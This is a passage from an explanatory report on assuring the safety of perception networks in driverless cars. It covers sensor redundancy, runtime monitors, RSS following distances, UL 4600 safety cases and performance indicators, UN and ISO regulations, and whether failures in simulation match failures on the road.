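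A developer using the method of Gottschalk and colleagues would need about 2.7 million objects to show that the correlation in this example is no higher than 0.001, almost as many as the roughly 3.0 million needed to test the combined system directly for one miss per million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence with a factor c, which would be 11 in the example with wet snow, but they justify a small c by physical reasoning, not measurement. When c is large, a second channel can still make the car safer, but it saves much less testing.

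How engineers combine the sensors also matters. Weast warns that a single channel that needs camera, radar and lidar together has no independence, even though the sensors overlap. The same concern applies to a network that fuses all the sensor data before detecting anything, because an error in that network can affect the result from every sensor. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) therefore supplements a main path, in which several AI models vote, with a second path that uses no AI. Its simpler algorithms are easier to inspect, though they may recognise less. *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes that a second model of the surroundings can reveal an error only if it doesn't contain the same error at the same moment. It also warns that developers may build the two models too similarly.

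### Monitors that decide when to distrust perception

A runtime monitor can look for unfamiliar images or for signs that the network is uncertain. Engineers can detect unfamiliar images by recording the activations that training images produce inside the network and measuring how far a new image's activations are from them. They can also train a second network to compress and rebuild the training images. This second network tends to rebuild unfamiliar images poorly, so a large difference between an image and its copy triggers an alarm. But the perception network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly, as SMIRK's did with many of the construction worker images that the system's anomaly check rejected. The perception network can also fail on an image that looks familiar.

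Engineers often estimate uncertainty with a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. If five networks give a pedestrian scores between 0.88 and 0.92, they agree, whereas scores ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 are a reason for the car to slow down. Agreement is reassuring only if the networks make different errors. Gottschalk and colleagues divided the letters into eight groups by how certain two networks were. In the most certain group, the correlation between the networks' errors was 1.0, so comparing their confidence would not have exposed those errors. Some of the letters may have been mislabeled.

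*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tested an ensemble of lidar detectors for cars. The detections that remained after voting matched most of the labelled cars in KITTI but fewer than half in nuScenes, where training had run for only about half the planned time. The ensemble estimates uncertainty only for its detections, so a monitor that relies on those estimates cannot flag a car the ensemble misses. The paper examined only one type of detector, and according to the paper, evidence for a product must come from the product's own ODD.

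Salvi and colleagues compared five monitors on street photographs. The monitors predicted errors from conditions such as weather and brightness, not from unfamiliar inputs or disagreement between networks. The shares of dangerous misses below are calculated from the study's results.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | False alarms, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
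| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Readable rules | 0% | 3% |

The neural network caught the largest share of dangerous misses, 85 per cent, but it flagged 77 per cent of images. Flagging that many at random would catch about 77 per cent of the misses, and the test contained only about a dozen, so the difference could easily be luck. A car that slowed down at every alarm would hardly be usable. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, even the readable rules would raise a false alarm about every three seconds, unless the car waited for several alarms in a row before reacting.

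### Keeping a safe distance

Engineers can also check the planner's decisions against fixed rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns five rules of careful driving into formulas. When one car follows another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B), or zero if the result is negative.

Here v₁ is the rear car's speed, v₂ is the front car's speed and t is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at a rate of at most a, and it must then brake at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest that the front car is assumed to brake.

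If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h and t is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 35 metres. When the gap falls below this, the rear car must respond and brake as the formula assumes, which gives it enough room to stop even if the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove from this that the rear car never hits the front one, provided the assumptions hold. A very large B would make the proof cover more cases, but the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still.

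The proof also assumes that the car knows the positions and speeds of other vehicles. If the vehicle ahead is stationary but perception measures its speed as 100 km/h, the formula gives a following distance of 35 metres, although the car needs 83. If perception misses the vehicle, the car does not calculate a following distance for it. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calls for a comparable safety method for perception.

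RSS offers some protection against things hidden from the car's sensors. Near a row of parked vans, the car must allow for a pedestrian who might step out at a reasonable speed, so it slows down before any sensor has detected her. But if she is standing in plain view and the detector misses her, the car treats the space as visible and empty.

Small measurement errors are easier to handle, and Weast suggests adding extra distance to allow for them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes other proposals, such as using the network's confidence scores or looking for contradictions between sensors. The braking values must also suit the road, since a car on ice cannot brake at 6 m/s². *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) discusses using separate values for small subsets of the ODD, but the car may choose the wrong subset.

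### What the developer still has to know

Each of these measures requires knowledge of when the network fails, though not an explanation of how it works. To restrict the ODD, developers must know the conditions in which detection becomes unreliable, and the car must recognise those conditions by a means that still works in them. To rely on a second channel, developers need the rate at which both channels miss the same object, which they cannot calculate from separate tests of each channel. Setting and checking a monitor's threshold requires enough examples of dangerous misses. RSS requires limits on the errors in position and speed, and separate evidence that perception has not missed a road user.

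For the printed van, much of this knowledge comes from physics, because the picture does not affect the distance the lidar measures. Physics is less useful for errors that come from training. If the camera and lidar networks were both trained on recordings with few wheelchair users, both might miss one, even though the lidar measured her position correctly.

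## The case for an argued safety case under UL 4600

A scenario library, an automated search, a mileage record and a second sensor each support only some conclusions about a car. A developer with all four can still be wrong about what they show together, for instance if its test scenarios come from the recordings used to train the detector. Supporters of the safety case therefore want the developer to write down why the whole car is acceptably safe and to name the evidence for every step. Independent assessors look for weak steps in this argument before release, and the developer keeps checking it against events on the road. A car whose network cannot be inspected can still be accepted, but the developer has to state its assumptions about the network so that others can challenge them.

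### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a standard for judging such arguments. Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit standards organisation, published it in 2020. Philip Koopman, whose work on rare surprises is discussed in the section on road mileage, was a principal contributor. A second edition followed in 2022, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced a third, with added examples for lorries.

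A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. "The taxi stops from 50 km/h within 26 metres on a wet road" is a claim, and brake measurements are evidence for it. The argument explains why measurements on one taxi with new tyres also hold for the rest of the fleet. The argument is easy to leave out because the measurements look convincing without it.

Much of UL 4600 lists topics for the developer to address, which Koopman sums up as "did you think of that?" In the December 2019 draft that the committee voted on, each topic has one of four grades. Every safety case must cover the mandatory topics. A developer can omit a required topic only if it cannot apply to the vehicle, and a highly recommended one only with a stated reason. Recommended topics are optional. The lists extend beyond driving to maintenance, software tools and the behaviour of passengers.

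The draft covers sensing, perception and machine learning separately. For perception, the developer has to argue that the system's object categories suit the ODD and that the car copes with objects that fit none of them. For machine learning, the draft's topics include gaps in the training data, the independence of the test data, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and changes to the network after release. A developer whose training images contain few wheelchair users at night would have to state this in the safety case and explain why the car is acceptably safe anyway.

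UL 4600 sets no maximum miss rate or minimum test distance, so the developer proposes and defends the limits. It also doesn't prescribe any technology or design, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog. A company can therefore use an opaque detector and still conform if its argument about the detector is credible. It can also keep using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, whose results become evidence in the larger argument. ISCaP, the method for turning missed frames into a crash rate, could supply another part of that argument.

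Experts from the development team judge the technical substance of the safety case, and an independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether its claims lead to evidence. Safe Autonomy explains that this assessor can work for the company.

### Pedestrians at night: one branch of the argument

In an invented example, a driverless taxi operates on lit city streets at up to 50 km/h, and its developer claims that it detects pedestrians in time at night. The developer counts a detection as late if a pedestrian is in clear view at 30 metres but the system first reports her when she is closer. The claim allows at most one late detection in 10,000 encounters.

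| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty metres is enough to stop | Brake tests on wet asphalt, with a stopping distance of 26 metres | Worn tyres, ice |
| The sensors receive a usable signal at 30 metres | Measurements on the darkest permitted street, with dark clothing | A failed street lamp, dirt on the lens |
| The detector reports the pedestrian by then | 60,000 recorded encounters, none of them late | Kinds of pedestrian that the recordings lack |
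| The taxi notices when a street is too dark | Light sensor checked on unlit roads | Glare from shop signs |

An engineer can establish most of this with a tape measure and a light meter, but the sub-claim about the detector rests on a sample. The sample has no late detections in 60,000 encounters. If the recordings represent the streets, the true rate of late detection is below one in 20,000 with 95 per cent confidence, and this upper bound is half the permitted rate.

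A reviewer then objects that hardly anyone in the recordings wore reflective strips. The objection is realistic, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2025 that the emergency braking systems in two of the three cars it tested tended not to detect a dummy wearing such strips. Writers on safety cases call such an objection a defeater, because the claim cannot be accepted until someone answers it.

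Suppose 1 per cent of pedestrians at night wear reflective strips. The detector can then be late for at most one in 200 of them if their contribution is to stay within the remaining one in 20,000. About 600 staged encounters without a late detection would show this with 95 per cent confidence. Allowing for an error in either result, the two together support the original claim with at least 90 per cent confidence.

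The 600 runs address the objection only for the jackets on the test track. The detector might also be late in detecting a person standing behind a lit railing, for the same unknown reason. With a written argument, reviewers can at least see where the reasoning depends on the recordings being representative.

### A threshold that can prove the developer wrong

Under UL 4600, the developer attaches safety performance indicators (SPIs) to claims in the safety case. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing that threshold shows that a claim is false. A performance figure such as average detection distance becomes an SPI only once the developer has stated which value would refute which claim.

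For the taxi, the obvious SPI is the number of late detections in service. If the true rate were exactly the permitted one in 10,000, the fleet would average ten late detections per 100,000 encounters, and 16 or more would occur by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. The developer could therefore set the threshold at 16 per 100,000 encounters. If the true rate were twice the permitted one, the count would reach that threshold about 84 per cent of the time. Many late detections would do no harm, because the taxi needs only 21 metres to stop on a dry road, so the developer can use the SPI to find the problem before anyone is hurt.

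To count late detections, the company needs to know when pedestrians were in view but not yet detected. If the detector first reports a woman at 12 metres, software can trace her back through the stored lidar data and establish that she was already in view at 40 metres. This doesn't work for a pedestrian the detector never reports, because the software has no detection to trace back from. To find those pedestrians, the company needs people to review a random sample of recordings, or a separate detector that makes different errors.

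An SPI can also test an assumption, such as this branch's assumption that 1 per cent of pedestrians wear reflective strips. If the taxis start serving a district with night-time roadworks and the share rises to 3 per cent, the evidence is consistent with up to 1.5 late detections per 10,000 encounters from this group alone. The claim is then no longer supported, even if no detection has been late.

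Suppose the fleet records 16 late detections, and in 11 of them the pedestrian was standing in front of an illuminated bus shelter. The claim is false, and so is the overall claim that the taxi is safe at night, unless another part of the argument compensates. The company could limit the taxis to 30 km/h after dark, because at that speed they stop in about 11 metres on a wet road, while engineers look for the cause, change the detector and test it again. They also have to reconsider the 60,000 recordings, which evidently did not represent the streets. If the claim about detecting cyclists relies on the same recordings, it needs new evidence too, and the written argument makes this dependence easy to find.

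The bus shelter was an unknown triggering condition in the terms of ISO 21448. Advocates of UL 4600 expect developers to discover some such conditions after release. They want the safety case to explain why the remaining ones should be rare, how the company will notice them, and how quickly it will respond. The developer can track the rate of discovery with a separate SPI. If new conditions keep appearing as often as in the first month, the claim that few remain is false.

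Planning for discoveries on public roads faces a serious objection. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) studied Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's first framework for approving automated driving systems, which also relies heavily on road tests and surveillance after approval. He concludes that the regulation never resolves the uncertainties during approval and makes the public subjects of an experiment that continues after the cars go on sale. An SPI doesn't remove this problem, since pedestrians have not agreed to take part in the 100,000 encounters. Defenders of the SPI can answer that unknown conditions will exist regardless of the paperwork, and that a company looking for late detections has a better chance of finding them before a collision.

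The term SPI is also used more loosely. A European Commission presentation of October 2026, summarised on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, applies it to any measurable indicator of safety in operation. The researchers tested whether such indicators could distinguish crashes from normal driving in SHRP2, an American collection of recordings of human drivers. Following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both are useful warnings of risky driving, but like the RSS distance rule, they work only if perception has detected the vehicle ahead.

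### What companies publish

Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, published an outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim, that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, rests on claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Detecting pedestrians at night would belong under "proficient", and stopping safely after a sensor breaks under "fail-safe". Aurora completed the case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston, before it began driverless deliveries there in spring 2025.

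Before that launch, Aurora told investors what percentage of the safety case it had finished. The figure is a reasonable way to track a large project, but it doesn't measure risk, because a company could finish 99 per cent of its claims and still have a false one among them.

In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo divides hazards into those from the vehicle's architecture, such as a badly placed sensor; those from its driving behaviour, such as a turn across a cyclist's path; and those from running the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. Waymo also reviews the credibility of the case itself by checking whether the argument supports the top claim and whether each piece of evidence is sound. A later Waymo paper set out criteria for approving each new software release.

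*Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from MISRA, an industry body best known for its programming rules, offers a structure that any manufacturer could use. It treats the car as part of a transport service and extends the safety claims from development through manufacturing and operation to decommissioning. Including operation matters for perception because the claim about night-time performance depends on someone cleaning the lenses.

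Outsiders can judge whether these published outlines leave out an important hazard. They can also compare Waymo's crash record with human drivers', as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did. But they cannot tell from the outlines how often the detector is slow at night, where the company set its thresholds or whether the fleet has breached one. According to Safe Autonomy, UL 4600 doesn't require a developer to show the technical contents of its safety case to the public or to any third party, and an assessment report gives the degree of conformance without describing the case.

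### ISO/TS 5083 and the UN regulations

ISO/TS 5083, an international technical specification for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, also builds on a safety case. The draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), replaces a 2020 technical report and covers the choice of acceptance criteria, safe design, validation and operation after release. Most of its roughly 200 pages are annexes, including 20 informative pages on AI, which developers need not follow. The safety case has to show that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety", which is slightly more modest than UL 4600's claim that the product is safe. BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* exempts any system already in operation or under development when the document appeared, which leaves out the fleets now on the road.

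The UN's rules will matter more, because some countries will make them law. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, as Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* reports. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, which approve vehicle types before sale. The global regulation is a template that the United States, China, Canada and others can choose whether to turn into national law.

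The UN regulation is not yet in force. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and only objections from more than a fifth of them would stop it. It will therefore probably take effect at the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had forecast entry into force in roughly a month.

Both texts require a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks from development to the end of a vehicle's life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, describes the safety case as the centre of the regulation. The manufacturer must support the case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and must show that the simulation is credible and that it understands the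 simulation's limits. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report safety-relevant events to the authorities, and each car must store data to help investigators reconstruct such events.

The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative similarly told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

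This leaves much to the approval authority's judgement. The authority reviews the safety case and audits whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let it judge coverage by surroundings, driving skills, types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, but states that none of these is enough by itself. The authority can also order confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and can choose them based on the manufacturer's claims. For the taxi, an assessor who read the branch above might ask for a test with a dummy in a reflective jacket that the developer had not used.

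### Whether anyone must explain the network

None of these documents appears to require an explanation of how perception produces its output. UL 4600 and the UN rules leave the choice of technology to the developer. The AI annex of ISO/TS 5083 is not binding. Testing under the EU framework covers the behaviour of the whole system rather than what Eriksson calls "the mechanisms of specific components".

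The closest thing to such a requirement is a proposal by SAE International for the UN guidance. If a car collides with something during approval testing, the manufacturer would have to analyse and explain the root cause, and show what it has done about any part the system played. This is a demanding standard when the cause is a broken sensor. But if the system missed a pedestrian, the manufacturer could end its analysis at "unreliable detection in front of illuminated backgrounds", then retrain the network and pass a repeat of the test. It is unclear whether an authority would accept that explanation as a root cause.

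Other provisions restrict how a network may change. Mondaq lists a ban on self-modifying AI among the requirements. Earlier UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, recommends that companies validate AI before deployment and renew certification before an update significantly changes a certified function. These provisions help keep the evidence tied to the software that produced it, but they don't make the software easier to understand.

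The question may return for cars that run on a single network from sensors to steering. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine such end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, these systems offer limited insight into their decisions, their behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and the root causes of accidents are difficult to find. Japan suggested that the group identify the issues and discuss possible requirements specific to these systems before considering amendments. Under the group's proposed timetable, final drafts of the next amendments would be ready by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

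National rules are also changing. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, in July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is updating its voluntary guidance and lists the safety case as a possible chapter.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, thinks that a safety case gives engineers the wrong task. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In hazard analysis, by contrast, the analyst assumes that the system can cause an accident and tries to find out how. Leveson also points out that supporters had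 little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

Her main example is a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the safety case for this type of aircraft had not identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The contractor had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

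A company preparing to launch a taxi service is under similar pressure. The launch date is often public, and the people writing the safety case work for the company that set it. A team that has recorded 60,000 encounters without a late detection has little reason to look for reflective jackets. An opaque detector makes this worse. When engineers don't know what the network relies on, almost any explanation of its success will fit, including the favorable one, that it has learned what a person looks like.

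Supporters of safety cases have changed the method partly in response to such criticism. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask safety-case writers to search for defeaters and keep them in the record along with the answers. UL 4600's lists make the team consider hazards it might prefer to ignore. An SPI commits the company to accepting a particular result as a refutation, provided the company sets the threshold in advance and doesn't raise it after a bad month. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping the documents but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety.

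These are good answers to the complaint that a safety case contains only favourable evidence, but they are weaker on who challenges the case. Under UL 4600, the development team judges the technical substance of its own work. An approval authority under the UN regulation is more independent and can demand additional tests, but if it bases those tests on the manufacturer's claims, it may miss whatever the manufacturer missed.

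Publishing detector test results would help outsiders check a safety case. They can check how SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake, handled each pedestrian figure only because its developers released those results. Aurora and Waymo have published the structure of their arguments, but not the detector tests needed for the same check.

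## Whether perception fails in simulation as it fails on the road

A manufacturer that uses simulation to support its safety case under the new UN regulation must show that the simulation is credible. Engineers can check a braking simulation by comparing a simulated stop with a measured one, but simulated input to a perception network is harder to check because nobody can say which image details the network needs. In the survey *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), participants warned in about half of the follow-up responses that simulation may miss real conditions such as lighting and sensor noise.

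The answer matters most to supporters of automated search. An algorithm can try millions of dangerous situations only in a simulator, so its findings about perception depend on the simulated images or laser points. If the detector misses the same pedestrians there as on the road, a developer can find many of its weaknesses without understanding the network. If it doesn't, the search will find failures that only the simulator causes, and engineers will waste time trying to repeat them on the track. It will also miss failures that only real images cause, which will then appear in traffic. Supporters of road mileage see this as a reason to rely on real driving. Interpretability researchers want to check whether the network responds to the same things in simulation and on the road.

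### Four ways to put perception into a simulation

The example from the section on ISO 21448, in which a man crosses in front of the low sun, shows how the methods differ. In the simplest method, the simulator gives the planner a perfect list of objects, so the man is always on it. The search can reveal that the taxi brakes too late for a man it has detected, but not a perception failure. The dense reinforcement learning study had the same limitation on the test track.

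Engineers can also add errors to the list with a perception error model, which statistically removes or shifts objects about as often as the real system misses or misplaces them. The taxi now sometimes receives a list without the man. Engineers can then search for the longest gap in detection that the planner tolerates. The search runs quickly because the simulator doesn't have to produce images.

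A third method is to render synthetic camera images or lidar points from a three-dimensional model of the street. The real network processes this data and makes its own mistakes. This can reveal failures caused by an object's position, shape or background, to the extent that the simulator models them. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists common simulation shortcuts, including generic materials, low-resolution objects and random sensor noise of constant strength. If the simulated lens has no glare, the man stands out clearly against the sun and the taxi stops, so the test misses a failure that glare could cause on the road.

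Developers can add such effects. *VisionSIM* (2026) describes a simulator that engineers calibrate to one physical device. It reproduces how a reflective sign overloads a lidar's detector and creates ghost points, because its developers modelled both the overload and the stray reflections inside the sensor. Simulations can also omit much more basic things. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examined digital copies of two junctions, in Hannover and Los Angeles, as training data for roadside lidar detectors. The copies contained no walking pedestrians, and their objects were smaller and had fewer lidar points than real ones.

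The fourth method starts from recorded drives. If engineers replay a recording unchanged, the network receives the original pixels and repeats its mistakes. But the recording doesn't contain the images the camera would have taken if the taxi had braked earlier or driven a metre further to the left. Neural rendering can produce those images. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network trained on the images from one drive until it can calculate the view from other positions. Gaussian splatting represents the same scene as many small coloured blobs. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) uses these rather than NeRFs because they are faster to render and easier to edit. A world model generates the next camera images in response to the car's actions, using patterns learned from video.

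These reconstructions contain real façades, shadows and posters that no designer would think to model, so they can reveal failures that depend on them. They are less reliable for anything the recordings lack. World models can also produce plausible images while getting the sequence of events wrong. In a domino test outside driving, *WMEval* (2026) found that the world model Project Genie preserved the full chain of events in 3 of 15 runs, compared with 13 of 15 for the game engine Unity.

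### Why an error model cannot find a new triggering condition

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted an error model by running the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the 1,000 recorded street scenes in nuScenes and comparing its output with the human labels. They divided the area around the car into zones by distance and direction, and grouped objects by how much of each was visible. For each combination of zone and visibility, they estimated how likely a detected object was to stay detected, how far off its reported position was, and how likely a missed object was to reappear.

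Modelling detection as a chain, in which each frame's result depends on the previous one, can greatly raise the estimated chance of a long run of misses. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss her in ten particular frames in a row about once in 10 billion cases. If a missed pedestrian has an 80 per cent chance of being missed again in the next frame, this happens in about one case in 75.

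The team then simulated a jaywalking pedestrian 500 times for each of three sensor setups. With errors typical of the camera alone, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 per cent of runs. With lidar, or with all the sensors together, it never came that close. The camera put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the planner didn't foresee a collision. Detection rates alone would not have revealed this problem, because the camera detected her about as often as the other setups did.

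The model is less useful for finding unknown triggering conditions, because it reproduces only the errors that engineers measured. In an invented example, the recordings contain 1,000 pedestrians in one zone, ten of them in glare. The detector misses eight of those ten and 12 of the other 990. The fitted model therefore misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in that zone, whatever the light. That rate stays the same however many sunsets a search algorithm simulates, although the real detector misses 80 per cent of pedestrians in glare.

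Before the developer could fit a separate miss rate for glare, someone would have to suspect glare, label it in the recordings and count the misses. By then the engineers would have found the triggering condition without the search. The model also supplies rates where nobody has measured them. For example, the method used by Piazzoni and colleagues gives a zone with no data the average of its neighbours' rates.

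Their model leaves out false detections because it only alters objects that exist, so the simulated car never brakes for a shadow that the network mistakes for a person. They say the method's main limitation is that every type of error must be defined explicitly. They also cite other researchers' argument that photorealistic images are unnecessary if the planner's input contains the same distribution of errors as in reality. That is correct for testing a planner, but the developer doesn't know the distribution of errors for a condition nobody has recorded.

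### Seven simulated tests repeated on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether the results of a search in simulation recur with a real car. They built a digital copy of part of a Californian test track and simulated Apollo turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. The search varied when the pedestrian started walking, how far she went before hesitating and how long she hesitated. About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated cases counted as unsafe because the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

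The team then repeated seven of the cases with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Unsafe behaviour therefore recurred in five of the eight runs of unsafe cases (62.5 per cent), and safe behaviour in 14 of the 15 runs of safe ones (93.3 per cent). With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, from about 24 to 91 per cent for the first figure and from 68 to nearly 100 per cent for the second. But if the six unsafe runs had been spread at random over all 23, the chance of five or more falling among the eight runs of unsafe cases would have been less than 1 per cent. The search helped the team choose tests, which matters because eight people need half a day to set up the equipment.

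The result is much less informative about perception. When Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings, they attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. They blamed perception for only one run, in which it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and the car hit the dummy. They list causes for the track runs but not for the simulated ones, so it is unclear whether perception also failed in the simulation of that run. Apollo also detected obstacles mainly with lidar in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about how well a camera network handles glare or unusual clothing.

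*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* gives more direct evidence on cameras. It found that images from a pure software simulation matched real camera input poorly, which contributed to failures in the vehicle's behaviour. Tests that mixed real and virtual elements were closer to reality for both camera and lidar. The obstacles in these tests stood at distances such as 40 and 120 centimetres, so the size of the gap between simulation and reality may be quite different for a full-sized car at 50 km/h.

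### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Many comparisons measure average accuracy, which can be the same in simulation and on the road even if the failures are unrelated. Suppose a detector processes 10,000 real encounters with pedestrians and a simulated copy of each. It misses 100 in each set, so its accuracy is 99 per cent both times. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, only about one encounter would appear in both, and searching the simulator for failures would reveal practically nothing about which real pedestrians the detector would miss. If 90 encounters appeared in both, the search would be very useful.

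In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of similarity. They rebuilt 111 daytime scenes from nuScenes with a NeRF method called NeuRAD, then ran three object detectors and a network that maps lane lines, kerbs and crossings on both the real images and the rendered copies. They measured accuracy and also agreement, which they calculated by scoring the detections in each set of images as if those in the other set were correct. The last two rows are for networks they retrained on real images altered to look like rendered ones.

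| Network | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on rendered images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D, object detector | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR, object detector | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer, object detector | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |
| BEVFormer, retrained | 37.5 | 33.0 | 80.7 |
| Mapping network, retrained, tested in new areas | 25.2 | 24.3 | 73.9 |

All scores are out of 100. In the last row, accuracy differs by less than one point, but agreement is only 73.9. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, for instance if a lane line moves slightly too far to count as a match. Lindström and colleagues give no agreement score for two real drives through the same scene, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement the rendering caused.

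Retraining made each detector's results on simulated and real images agree more closely. But simulation tests of the retrained network aren't evidence about the old one, so the developer has to install the retrained version in the cars. Retraining can also make the car's perception worse. PETR's accuracy on real images fell from 38.6 to 31.4.

The study left out night scenes and heavy rain because, according to Lindström and colleagues, no neural rendering method for driving could handle lens flare or spray at the time. These are conditions in which a developer would most like to search for failures. NeuRAD also treats every moving object as rigid, which suits cars better than pedestrians.

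A search also moves the car off its recorded path. When the team shifted the camera sideways, the agreement for BEVFormer fell from 77 to 68 at one metre and to 60 at two metres. They had no real images from the shifted positions, so they could not tell whether poor rendering or a more difficult view caused the drop. This is a particular danger with an optimiser, because it searches for low scores and may find the places where the renderer works worst.

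More recent results look better, though their measures are also averages. *DecoupleGS* (2026) fed UniAD, a driving network that plans directly from images, with real images and with the output of four neural simulators. The average error of its planned path was 0.76 metres on real images, 0.82 on those from the paper's own simulator and between 0.94 and 1.15 on the others. The smallest time to collision was 3.5 seconds on real images and 2.4 to 3.3 in the simulators. A developer cannot tell from these averages whether UniAD planned badly in the same scenes on simulated images as on real ones.

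*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) passed real frames through the image processing of a simulator based on a world model, then gave a planner the original and processed versions of each frame. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0 per cent of frames. This is impressive for ordinary driving, but the simulation could still miss rare failures. In 100,000 frames, 99 per cent agreement would leave 1,000 in which the decisions differed. If the planner wrongly decided to go in 100 of the real frames, all 100 failures could be absent from the simulation.

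### The same output for different reasons

A network may give the same output for a real image and its synthetic copy but respond to different parts of them. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, give the example of a steering network that relies on lane boundaries in the real image and on artefacts in the sky in the synthetic one. A search algorithm could then miss a failure, because fading the lane markings in the simulator might not change the steering, while the same worn markings on a real road could send the car out of its lane.

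To look for such cases, the team used an algorithm that makes small changes to an image until the network's output shifts by a set amount. The changed pixels form a map of what the output depends on. The team compared these maps for 96 pairs of real and generated images, using ten image generators and three networks, one each for steering, drivable area and lane lines. As a control, the team planted a dependence, and the method detected it even though the outputs agreed.

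Agreement between outputs was a poor predictor of agreement between the maps. On 60 further pairs from two other scenes, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.07 to −0.02 across the three networks, where zero means no relation and −1 would mean that closer outputs always went with closer maps.

This supports the interpretability researchers' argument that matching outputs are not enough, but the outputs often didn't match well. With the basic generator, the drivable areas in the real and generated images overlapped by only 38 per cent on average. The ranking of the generators for steering and lane lines also changed with another method of drawing the maps. Safaei and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic tool and have not shown that a difference between the maps predicts a failure on the road.

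### Validating a simulator for a stated use

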